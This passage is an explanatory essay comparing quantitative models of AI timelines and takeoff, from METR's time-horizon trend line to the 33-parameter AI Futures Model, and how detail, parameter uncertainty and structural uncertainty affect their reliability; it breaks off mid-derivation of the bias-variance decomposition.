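# When detailed models of AI takeoff mislead more than simple ones

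## What the forecasts predict and what counts as detail

AI companies now use AI systems for much of the research that produces the next AI systems. Forecasters who study this loop try to predict when AI will do all of that research without human help, and how fast AI will improve after that. Their methods vary widely in detail. Some forecasters estimate the date by fitting a line to a graph and reading off the year it crosses a threshold. Others estimate it by repeatedly running a simulation with equations for human labour, chips, algorithms and the feedback among them.

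In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used both simple trend lines and a detailed simulation to forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their simplest method extends AI's recent gains in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, in a straight line. The line reaches the threshold in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs. They also ran the AI Futures Model, a simulation with dozens of inputs, and kept only the simulated histories that matched a new estimate of how much AI already speeds up AI research. That gave a median of February 2027, partly because the simulation lets further automation speed up the work. A different trend line, drawn through employees'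 own reports of how much AI helps them, gave mid-2028. Anyone planning around these dates has to decide whether the simulation's extra detail makes it more or less trustworthy than the trend lines.

### Timelines and takeoff

An AI timeline forecasts when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from one stated high level of ability to a much higher one. Each forecaster chooses both levels, so takeoff figures from different models often cover different periods. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, Lifland counted from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, and gave a median of two years with about a one-in-five chance of more than ten. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa, puts the start of takeoff later, at the Superhuman AI Researcher, and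 does not model what follows. (METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.) The AI Futures Project, which built the AI Futures Model, starts from an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Timeline forecasts can be checked against some data as new AIs appear. For example, METR's time horizon measures the longest tasks an AI can complete at a stated success rate, with length counted in hours of skilled human work, and each new AI adds a data point. Takeoff forecasts have no comparable data, because nobody has observed a takeoff. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think a dramatic acceleration is possible, but they found limited data on how quickly research ideas get harder to find, no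 data on which research tasks will resist automation, and no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as months-long training runs would delay progress.

The companies hold some of the missing evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the assessors deep access and then redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the basis for the conclusions.

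Waiting for a more precise forecast may help less than one would hope. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which improvements to AI arrive at random times, and increasingly often as AI gets better. It proves that the relative uncertainty about the time remaining does not shrink as the explosion approaches, even for an observer who knows every parameter. For example, once improvements arrive four times as fast, a forecast of twenty months, give or take five, becomes five months, give or take one and a quarter. The error is smaller in months, but there is also less time left to act. The theorem covers one tractable model, and real progress need not follow it.

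### Effective compute

Most of these models use a single number to measure how much has gone into an AI. This is usually effective compute, which is the computing power used to train the AI multiplied by how efficiently current algorithms use it. In METR's simpler model, computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold (2.6 × 5).

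Because gains from chips and algorithms multiply, doubling the pace of overall progress requires more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress if chip growth stays the same. If AI's help with research doubles the overall pace, one year brings two years' worth of growth in effective compute, or 13 × 13 = 169-fold. Chips still supply a factor of 2.6, so algorithms must supply a factor of 65 instead of 5, which is about 2.6 years of algorithmic progress at the old pace. Cotra (2026) uses the same reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and arrives at 2.5 to 3 times. A headline figure for "acceleration" therefore means little without knowing whether it refers to algorithms, effective compute or the people doing the research.

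Effective compute is also less well defined than a single number makes it seem. A more efficient algorithm reaches the same capability with less computing power, so, as the AI Futures Project concedes, someone has to choose a measure of capability before effective compute can be defined.

### Four things that "detailed" can mean

In the plainest sense, a detailed model is one with many parameters, which are numbers the modeller must estimate or guess before running it. METR counts 33 in the AI Futures Model and 8 in its own simpler one. Such counts can mislead badly, because in practice the eight-parameter model behaves more like a two-parameter one. Kwa ran a sensitivity analysis on it, changing the inputs to see how far the result moved. Two parameters accounted for most of the movement: how steeply software improvements get harder to find, and how much more capable AI must become to automate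 a further share of research tasks. The others had modest effects. Even the relative importance of labour and computing power barely shifted the date, because both grow fast in the model.

By contrast, the larger model's forecast depends heavily on one of its 33 parameters, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. By Kwa's account, changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A modeller could add twenty other parameters that hardly change the forecast.

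Detail can also mean more mechanisms, which are causes that the model represents explicitly, such as AI speeding up AI research. The number of mechanisms and the number of parameters needn't rise together. In one extension of their model, Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between making an improvement and putting it to use. This adds one parameter, but any delay above zero stops the model's growth from reaching infinity in finite time.

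Another kind of detail is finer resolution, which divides the same causes into smaller pieces. The main model in the same paper starts from a smooth feedback equation that, with the illustrative numbers, reaches infinity after about 17 months. The paper then replaces the smooth curve with separate ideas arriving at random. This leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged but produces a range of dates instead of a single one. Resolution can also concern which actors a model includes. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* follows one leading American company, and Lifland agreed on AXRP that several close rivals could change the story, for instance by narrowing the gap between the AI a company has internally and the AI it has released.

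Some detail also goes into estimating a few inputs rather than into the equations. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how quickly AI is taking over research tasks that previously only humans could do. It combines the time-horizon trend with data on how long tasks take people, and assumes a particular mathematical shape for the distribution of the rare, very long ones. The result is a ratio that must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. The estimate is 3.45, but even after this work the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so it includes values on both sides of 1.

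Anyone who calls a model "too detailed" needs to say which kind of detail they mean. The statistical argument against extra detail is that each guessed number adds error. That argument is strongest against uncertain parameters that affect the result, and much weaker against a finer time step.

### Uncertainty in the numbers and in the equations

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values that go into a model. The standard way to handle it is Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the model many times, with every parameter drawn at random from a plausible range, and looking at the spread of results. Tadepalli's paper shows why this is better than a single run with the best guesses. An explosion in that model requires two ratios to be above 1, one for AI's growing range of tasks and one for its growing efficiency at them. The best estimates are 3.45 and 1.07, so a single run produces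 an explosion. Only 49% of the random draws do, because the efficiency ratio is so close to 1.

In these draws, whether an explosion occurs depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

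A percentage from a Monte Carlo simulation is only as reliable as the input ranges behind it. Kwa calls the inputs to METR's model "basically educated guesses", and running the simulation many times doesn't make those guesses more accurate. Some values can't be determined from the data even in principle, which statisticians call an identifiability problem. In Tadepalli's model, the level of AI technology has no natural unit, so data can determine the two ratios but not all of the individual quantities that make them up.

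Structural uncertainty is doubt about a model's equations, so randomly sampling their parameters doesn't capture it. Ord (2026) gives an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Many takeoff models reduce to the equation $\dot{A} = kA^r$, where $A$ is AI's capability, $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which it grows, and $k$ and $r$ are parameters. Growth is exponential if $r$ is exactly 1, but if $r is even slightly higher, capability reaches infinity at a finite date (a "singularity"), which modellers take as a sign that the equation has stopped applying. Faster-than-exponential growth therefore seems to imply a singularity.

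Ord shows that the implication comes from the choice of equation. For any rule $\dot{A} = f(A)$, the time needed to climb from a starting level $A_0$ to infinity is

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

With $f(A) = A\log A$ the integral is infinite, so capability never reaches a singularity, even though it grows faster than any exponential. No value of $r$ in $kA^r$ produces that curve, so a sensitivity analysis can find it only by changing the equation.

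The eventual test of these models is forecast skill, meaning their accuracy on outcomes that weren't used to build them, compared with a simple baseline such as "the trend continues". Without the baseline, forecasters get credit for predictions that anyone would have got right. Calibration is a separate measure. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, and checking this takes many forecasts.

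A modeller can avoid the wait by running a backtest, which means withholding part of the past data, building the model on the rest, and checking it against what was withheld. Kwa would like to run one on METR's model but thinks it probably isn't feasible, since AI automated very little AI research before 2025 and that automation is the main thing the model describes. Lifland told AXRP that he gives some weight to fitting past data when setting the AI Futures Model's parameters, which is sensible but isn't a backtest, because the modeller has already seen the data.

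### Four ways a forecast can mislead

The most obvious way for a forecast to fail is to get the central date wrong, and simple methods can do this. In 1960, as Li and colleagues recount, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the prediction was wrong. Recent AI forecasts have mostly missed in the other direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd had all expected slower progress than occurred.

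A range that is too narrow does a different kind of harm, because it leads people to ignore possibilities outside it. METR's assessors estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance. One such surprise doesn't prove bad calibration, and METR would not have been surprised if overall progress had been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues still treated the surprise as a failure of the model and looked for the cause.

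A forecast can also get the date right but be wrong about what drives the result. In the standard equation, the result seems to depend entirely on $r$, the strength of the returns to better AI. Ord argues that modellers have neglected the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. If that time stays fixed, no singularity can occur, however fast the improvements grow. Somebody who trusts the standard account will focus on measuring research returns. On Ord's account, they should also track how long it takes to train and deploy each new AI, and a government that wanted to slow a takeoff could try to lengthen that time.

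Finally, a forecast can seem to rest on more evidence than it does. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated the arrival of the Automated Coder in three ways, using time horizons, AI company revenue, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. The three dates were close, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. But all three methods feed into the same simulation, so a mistake in its projection of effective compute would shift all three dates at once. The group also admits that its members may have unconsciously favoured parameter values that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters. The three dates are still some evidence, but less than three independent estimates would be, and how closely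 they agree doesn't show how much less.

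## How the AI models are built, from a trend line to 33 parameters

A forecast of this kind estimates when a quantity that grows as AI improves will reach the level that marks the milestone. The simplest models extend the quantity's past growth. More detailed ones calculate the growth from causes such as chips, researchers and spending, so modelers have to supply numbers for each cause.

### METR's trend line

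The trend line starts from software tasks that both AIs and skilled people attempt. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI.) METR runs each AI about eight times on each task, then fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the time a person needs:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a - b\log h), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

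Here $h$ is the human time, $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted separately for each AI, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI's predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, gives both.

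To get a forecast, METR plots the horizons of leading AIs against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through them. A straight line on that scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals:

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/D},$$

where $H_0$ is the horizon today, $t$ is the time from now and $D$ is the doubling time.

Even this model requires choices, such as which period to fit. When METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, the doubling time was 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days for AIs released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The longest horizon at that point was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Getting from there to a working month, about 167 hours, takes five doublings, or 32 months at the slowest rate, 21 at the middle one and a little over 14 at the fastest.

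The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older AIs and higher ones for recent AIs made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although METR was testing mostly the same AIs. Long tasks matter most for the forecast, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

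METR published the current version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new plot includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. AIs did worse on work that called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A line fitted to tasks that computers can mark may therefore be a poor guide to the parts of research that they can't.

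The trend line leaves out every cause of progress, so its forecast doesn't change if chip production slows or AI starts to speed up research. It predicts when AI will reach a given time horizon, but somebody still has to decide which horizon counts as the milestone. The AI Futures Project finds it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo has wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those two horizons are about ten doublings apart, or 3.7 years at the rate since 2023.

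### The three-parameter uplift model

Coding uplift makes the threshold easier to set, because it measures directly what the milestone is about. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a small model that extrapolates it. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives engineers no help at all, so the forecasters work with the excess over 1 and assume that this excess doubles at a constant rate. If $u_0$ is uplift today, $u^*$ is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives and $D$ is the doubling time, then the wait is

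$$t^* = D \log_2\!\left(\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}\right).$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the excess, meaning the uplift minus 1. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19 \approx 4.25$ doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the arrival of the Automated Coder around May 2028.

Now suppose that uplift today is only 1.2. The excess has to grow from 0.2 to 19, a factor of 95, which takes 6.57 doublings or about 33 months. If engineers now work at 1.2 times their normal speed instead of twice, the excess is five times smaller and the forecast is a year later.

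Both starting values are defensible. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's April 2026 survey of its own staff gave an average of 4, and starting from that value makes the wait only 13 months. The uplift required at the milestone matters less. The full AI Futures Model implies 32 in its median case, and using that instead of 20 adds about three and a half months.

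The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the AI in the second survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again to 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. The surveys aren't quite comparable, because the first figure is a median among staff chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

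Engineers probably overstate how much AI helps them. If they always report twice the true excess, the estimated starting value will be too high, but the doubling time will still be right. A bias that grows as the AIs become more impressive would distort both.

The model doesn't represent chips, staff or algorithms. It works if whatever has been driving uplift so far keeps driving it at the same pace. It stops at the Automated Coder, so it can't forecast takeoff.

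### Kwa's eight-parameter model

METR's simpler model puts the feedback into the equations. AI does part of the research, the research improves AI, and the improved AI does a larger part:

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log(CS) - \log E_{hac})\big).$$

- $S$ is software efficiency, a multiplier on what each unit of computing power can achieve, and $S'$ is the speed at which it grows.
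- $L$ is human research labour. Kwa has it doubling every year until 2029 and growing 10% a year after that.
- $C$ is computing power. It grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more and more slowly. $CS$ is effective compute.
- $f$ is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do.
- $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how strongly research output responds to more labour and to more computing power.
- $\beta$ sets how much harder improvements become as software gets better.
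- $E_{hac}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks.
- $v$ is the "automation velocity", which sets how quickly gains in effective compute turn into further automation.

People in this model work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when AI can do 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. The $L/(1-f)$ term represents this concentration. Extra people add less and less, so with values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, where $\alpha$ is about 0.21, a hundredfold concentration raises research output only about 2.6-fold ($100^{0.21}$). Computing power matters more, because with $\zeta$ at about 0.69, a year's 2.6-fold growth in it raises research output 1.9-fold by itself.

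The meaning of $\beta$ is easier to see after dividing the first equation by $S$, which makes the left-hand side the growth rate. To keep that rate constant, research output has to rise by a factor of $10^\beta$ each time software gets ten times better. Kwa's range for $\beta$ is 0.3 to 1, so research output has to double at the low end and rise tenfold at the high end.

The automation velocity has an even wider range. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute. By the same formula, going from 50% to 99% takes between a thousandfold and a 240-million-fold increase. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, as it did in January 2026, reaching 99% would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 years at the high end. So it isn't surprising that $v$ and $\beta$ moved Kwa's forecast more than any other parameters.

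Kwa deliberately made three conservative assumptions, each of which rules out a way for progress to speed up. One is that time horizons don't grow faster than exponentially. Kwa leaves time horizons out of the model and starts from a direct estimate that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Another is that AI never automates everything, because the logistic curve approaches 100% without reaching it.

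The third is that no task can stand in for another. If people are still needed for a tenth of the work, the speed-up from AI can't exceed tenfold, however fast the AIs are. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work, the maximum speed-up is $1/(1-f)$. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution between tasks.

One choice has the opposite effect. The model multiplies labour and computing power together, in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas form, so enough chips could make up for any shortage of people. Lifland considers that implausible. Kwa replies that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period that matters, so the choice has little effect on the date.

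The model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill. It also leaves out the wider economy, so AI companies' budgets follow the same schedule however profitable their AIs become.

### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, has less feedback than Kwa's model but traces causes further back, treating computing power as something companies buy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, and then when somebody could afford it.

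Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra used a weighted average of several guesses based on biology. Most start from the computing power of the human brain and differ in how far ahead the AI has to learn to plan, from seconds to years. Longer planning horizons require more computation in training. The highest guess was $10^{45}$ operations, an estimate of all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. Training GPT-3, the leading AI of the time, took about $10^{23}$.

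The supply side has three trends: how much companies will spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar buys, and how much algorithms improve. Their product is the effective compute available each year, and AI arrives when this reaches the requirement. Cotra's trends implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. At that pace, each tenfold increase in the requirement delays AI by 1.8 years.

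The essay argues that the growth rates mattered more than the anchors, which attracted most of the attention. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the brain anchor with a planning horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. Cotra had spent the least time on her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was based mainly on one study of six image-recognition systems and later proved far too low.

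Bio Anchors leaves out any effect of AI on its own development. Its three trends continue at their assumed rates no matter how good AI gets, so the model can produce a timeline but not an accelerating takeoff.

### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson added that feedback while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in 2020, to AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find using the AI profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year.

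The calculation is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute the second AI needs than the first, and Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, though anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The speed comes from multiplying three things that can all grow:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \frac{\text{computation}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{dollars}.$$

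*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the machinery behind the speed. The model has three production functions, for ordinary goods and services, for hardware research and for software research. Each combines capital, human labour and AI using a formula known as constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With two inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$, it is

$$Y = \left(a X_1^{\rho} + (1-a) X_2^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

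The parameter $\rho$ sets how easily one input can replace the other. When $\rho$ is strongly negative, output depends almost entirely on whichever input is scarcer, so a factory with a million robots and no electricity makes nothing. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas form used in Kwa's model.

At each time step, the economy reinvests part of its output in chips and research. This produces better hardware, better software and larger training runs, which let AI take over more tasks in all three sectors. Automation raises output, so there is more to reinvest. Population and some productivity growth come from outside the model.

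Davidson also reports how the answer changed as the model got more detailed, which few modellers do. In a toy version with only human investment, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, then 2.5-fold once companies can no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips that they use for one training run. Crossing the gap takes about 8 years. Modelling the investment more carefully, with bottlenecks that the toy version ignored, lengthens that to 12 years. Adding AI automation then shortens it to 5.

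Davidson then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, and the median fell to 3 years without any new mechanism. About half of the fall occurs because the inputs depend on one another. If AI that can do everything is fairly easy to train, the gap between it and today's AI can't be very large, so simulations with an easy target also have a short distance to cover. This dependence reduces the median distance from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold, and the time to about 4 years. The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work removes another year. The model's online documentation gives a slightly longer median, 3.6 years.

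The mechanisms moved the forecast in opposite directions, so a forecaster who added only the bottlenecks would have ended up further from the final answer than one who kept the toy model. The final answer may not be closer to the truth, because the gap is still a guess with a range of seven orders of magnitude.

Epoch AI wrote the code and put the model online with sliders for its inputs (Epoch AI, *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). The posted Monte Carlo results come from 10,000 draws. Davidson says the main things the model leaves out are data, the delay between developing an AI and deploying it, and sudden breakthroughs. It also can't represent a new approach to AI that succeeds where the old one would have failed with any amount of computing power.

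### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an integrated assessment model. It links a model of AI development to a model of the whole economy, as climate economists link models of the atmosphere and the economy. It has three modules. The AI development module estimates how much effective compute a given investment buys. The automation module determines which tasks AI can do with that compute and how many "digital workers" it can supply for them. The macroeconomic module calculates the output that people and AIs produce, part of which is reinvested in AI.

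*GATE* differs most from earlier models in how it sets investment. Cotra projected spending forward as a trend. In *GATE*, an imaginary planner who can see the future chooses how much to consume and how much to invest to maximize total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. If AI is going to be very productive, the planner builds data centres early and at huge scale. The main constraint is that building faster costs more per chip. Real companies have worse foresight and compete with one another, so the model is closer to an estimate of how much investment would be worthwhile than a forecast of what companies will do.

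For a starting price, Epoch used Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about \$30,000 and could do about $3\times10^{22}$ operations a year, or $10^{18}$ per dollar. Hardware efficiency $H$ and software efficiency $S$ then improve according to equations of the same form:

$$\frac{\dot H}{H} = \theta_H H^{-\phi_H} I_H^{\lambda_H}, \qquad \frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta_S S^{-\phi_S} I_S^{\lambda_S}.$$

Here $I$ is the money spent on research in each field, $\theta$ is how productive that spending is initially, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly extra spending loses its effect. The exponent $\phi$ makes further progress harder as the technology improves, and $\phi_S$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in Kwa's model. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware helps only with chips companies haven't bought yet.

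These equations include money but have no separate term for AI researchers, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, which increases research funding. This approach suits a model of growth over decades, but it describes less well an AI company whose own AIs are already writing its code.

Like Davidson's model, *GATE* allows for the possibility that spending more computing power on running AIs brings automation sooner. A company can get better results from the same AI by letting it think for longer, which costs computing power every time somebody uses it. If $C_T$ is the effective compute used in training and $\iota$ is the multiple of normal running costs that the user is willing to pay, then the AI performs like one trained with

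$$C_T \times \iota^{1/m}.$$

Epoch puts $m$ between 1 and 2. With $m=2$, running an AI with 100 times as much compute improves it as much as training it with 10 times as much. This substitution works only up to a limit, beyond which further gains require training a bigger AI.

This model treats all training as one continuous run that constantly receives more compute. Epoch argues that when training budgets grow exponentially, the latest additions are much larger than everything before them, so the timing of individual runs hardly matters over the long term. Timing could matter a great deal in a takeoff lasting a year, because a company might have time for only a few runs.

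The model also leaves out data, and any productivity growth that doesn't come from AI. Epoch AI's documentation lists three optional add-ons: investors who are unsure how much computing power full automation needs, workers who can't move to new jobs, and research that benefits people other than those who pay for it. It also warns that a strange result may mean the solver failed to find the planner's best plan, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether the result jumps.

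### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model again covers research inside the AI company, but in much more detail. Kwa counted 33 parameters in February 2026, but the August version added some parts, so the number may have changed.

The model has three stages, all using the same equations. In the first, AI takes over coding until the company has an Automated Coder. In the second, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, producing a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, AI improves itself on the way to superintelligence. The modellers define superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

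In the coding loop, when effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The share follows a logistic curve like Kwa's, except that this curve levels off at 105% and so reaches full automation at a finite level of effective compute. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary. The AI Futures Project set the ceiling above 100% because otherwise people would always be better than AI at some important coding task, which the group considers unrealistic.

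The company then divides its programmers and AIs among the tasks, and a CES formula with $\rho=-2$ combines the results, so slow tasks hold back fast ones, though less severely than under Amdahl's law. Many workers in parallel are less useful than a few very fast ones, so the model takes roughly the square root of total coding labour. A fourfold rise in labour, for example, counts as about a twofold one.

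Code alone doesn't produce research results, because researchers also need chips to run experiments. A second CES formula combines coding labour with those chips, with $\rho$ at about $-0.15$. If the two have equal weight to begin with and the supply of chips stays the same, the twofold rise in labour becomes a 1.4-fold rise in experiments. (The equal weights are for illustration.) The model multiplies this by research taste to get research effort $R$, which improves software through the same kind of equation as before:

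$$\dot S = S^{1-\beta} R.$$

Better software raises effective compute, which starts the loop again. AI quadrupled the coding labour, but software progress sped up by only 40%. As software gets better, $\beta$ makes each further gain harder. More coding automation speeds up progress less and less as a takeoff proceeds, because the company runs short of chips for experiments.

In versions of the model before August 2026, better software immediately made the company's best AI more capable. The current version simulates the training run, so a better algorithm doesn't affect the company's best AI until the company has trained a new one with it. This makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

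Research taste provides a second loop, and it can keep accelerating without any extra chips or coders. The modellers gave the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a top researcher about 3.7, which means that the top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. AI's taste then rises as a power of effective compute. Let $m$ be the number of times that taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With chips and coding fixed, research effort grows in proportion to $S^m$, so

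$$\dot S \propto S^{1+m-\beta}.$$

This is the equation $\dot A = kA^r$ that Ord analyses, with $r = 1+m-\beta$. Growth accelerates if $m$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, if AI's judgement improves faster than ideas become harder to find. That happened in 38% of simulations in the version from the end of 2025, with Lifland's settings. The real model also limits how good AI's judgement can get, so progress eventually slows instead of reaching infinity.

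The taste scale is least certain above the human range, where the third stage takes place. If three standard deviations of human talent make a researcher 3.7 times as good at choosing experiments, then an AI nine standard deviations above the median would be about 50 times as good as the median researcher. Kwa has no idea whether that is right, and no researcher that good exists to measure. In August, early results from a test by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise the top researcher's figure from 3.7 to 4 and to make AI's taste improve a little faster in the model. Those results can help set the start of the scale, but not the values far above the human range.

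The model still needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder takes. The AI Futures Project uses three methods to estimate this, which differ in how they set the automation curve. In the methods based on time horizons and revenue, the forecasters guess the value at which an Automated Coder would arrive, then extrapolate the trend until it reaches that value. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. As of August, the leading AIs were gaining about 15 points a year.

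For uplift, the forecasters enter today's value and its doubling time rather than setting the milestone directly. These two inputs fix the shape of the curve, and the model calculates where full automation falls. This is how the big model incorporates the three-parameter uplift model. The two models give very similar results far from the milestone, because uplift in the big model grows almost exponentially there. Its doubling time shortens closer to the milestone.

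The model describes research in detail but takes the company's chips and staff from a fixed schedule, so the company wouldn't buy extra chips even if its AI suddenly became far more valuable. In the model, AI also doesn't help design or make chips, and there is no wider economy for it to automate.

### Which mechanisms each model includes

A larger model can leave out parts of a smaller one. The AI Futures Model is the most detailed about research, but it lacks the hardware research and investment response in Davidson's 2023 model, which in turn lacks research taste and retraining. So when two of these models give different dates, the difference could come from what one adds, what it drops, or the numbers chosen for it. Davidson's sequence from 8 years to 12 to 5 is easier to learn from, because the distance stayed the same while the mechanisms changed.

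| Model | Research automation | Research taste | Investment response | Hardware research | Data limits | Retraining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR trend line | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Futures Project uplift model | Extends the trend in uplift, no feedback | No | No | No | No | No |
| METR eight-parameter model | Yes | No | No, fixed schedule | No | No | No |
| Bio Anchors | No | No | No, spending trend | No, price trend | No | No |
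| Full Takeoff Model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *GATE* | Only through research spending | No | Yes | Yes | No | No, training is continuous |
| AI Futures Model | Yes | Yes | No, fixed schedule | No | No, data keeps pace with algorithms | Yes, since August 2026 |

None of the seven models includes a limit on training data. The AI Futures Model comes closest to addressing it, by assuming that data progress keeps pace with algorithmic progress. Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where AI-generated data can't fully replace real data. If that is right, all seven models are too fast for the same reason, so comparing their dates won't reveal the error.

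## Theory of when an added mechanism lowers or raises error

Adding a limit on training data to one of these models would remove the error of leaving it out but risk a new one, because the forecaster would have to estimate how tight the limit is. Statistical theory gives a way to compare the two errors, at least when there are data to estimate from.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose the outcome is $Y = f + \varepsilon$. Here $f$ is the part a perfect model could predict, and $\varepsilon$ is chance, which averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. A forecaster fits a model to past data and gets the forecast $\hat f$. If chance had gone differently in the past, the same method would have given a different forecast. Write $E[\hat f]$ for the average over all those possible pasts. The error then has three parts:

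$$Y-\hat f = \varepsilon + \big(f - E[\hat f]\big) + \big(E[\hat f] - \hat f\big).$$

Now square both sides and take the average. The cross terms vanish, because $\varepsilon$ and the last part both average zero and future chance is independent of past chance. That leaves

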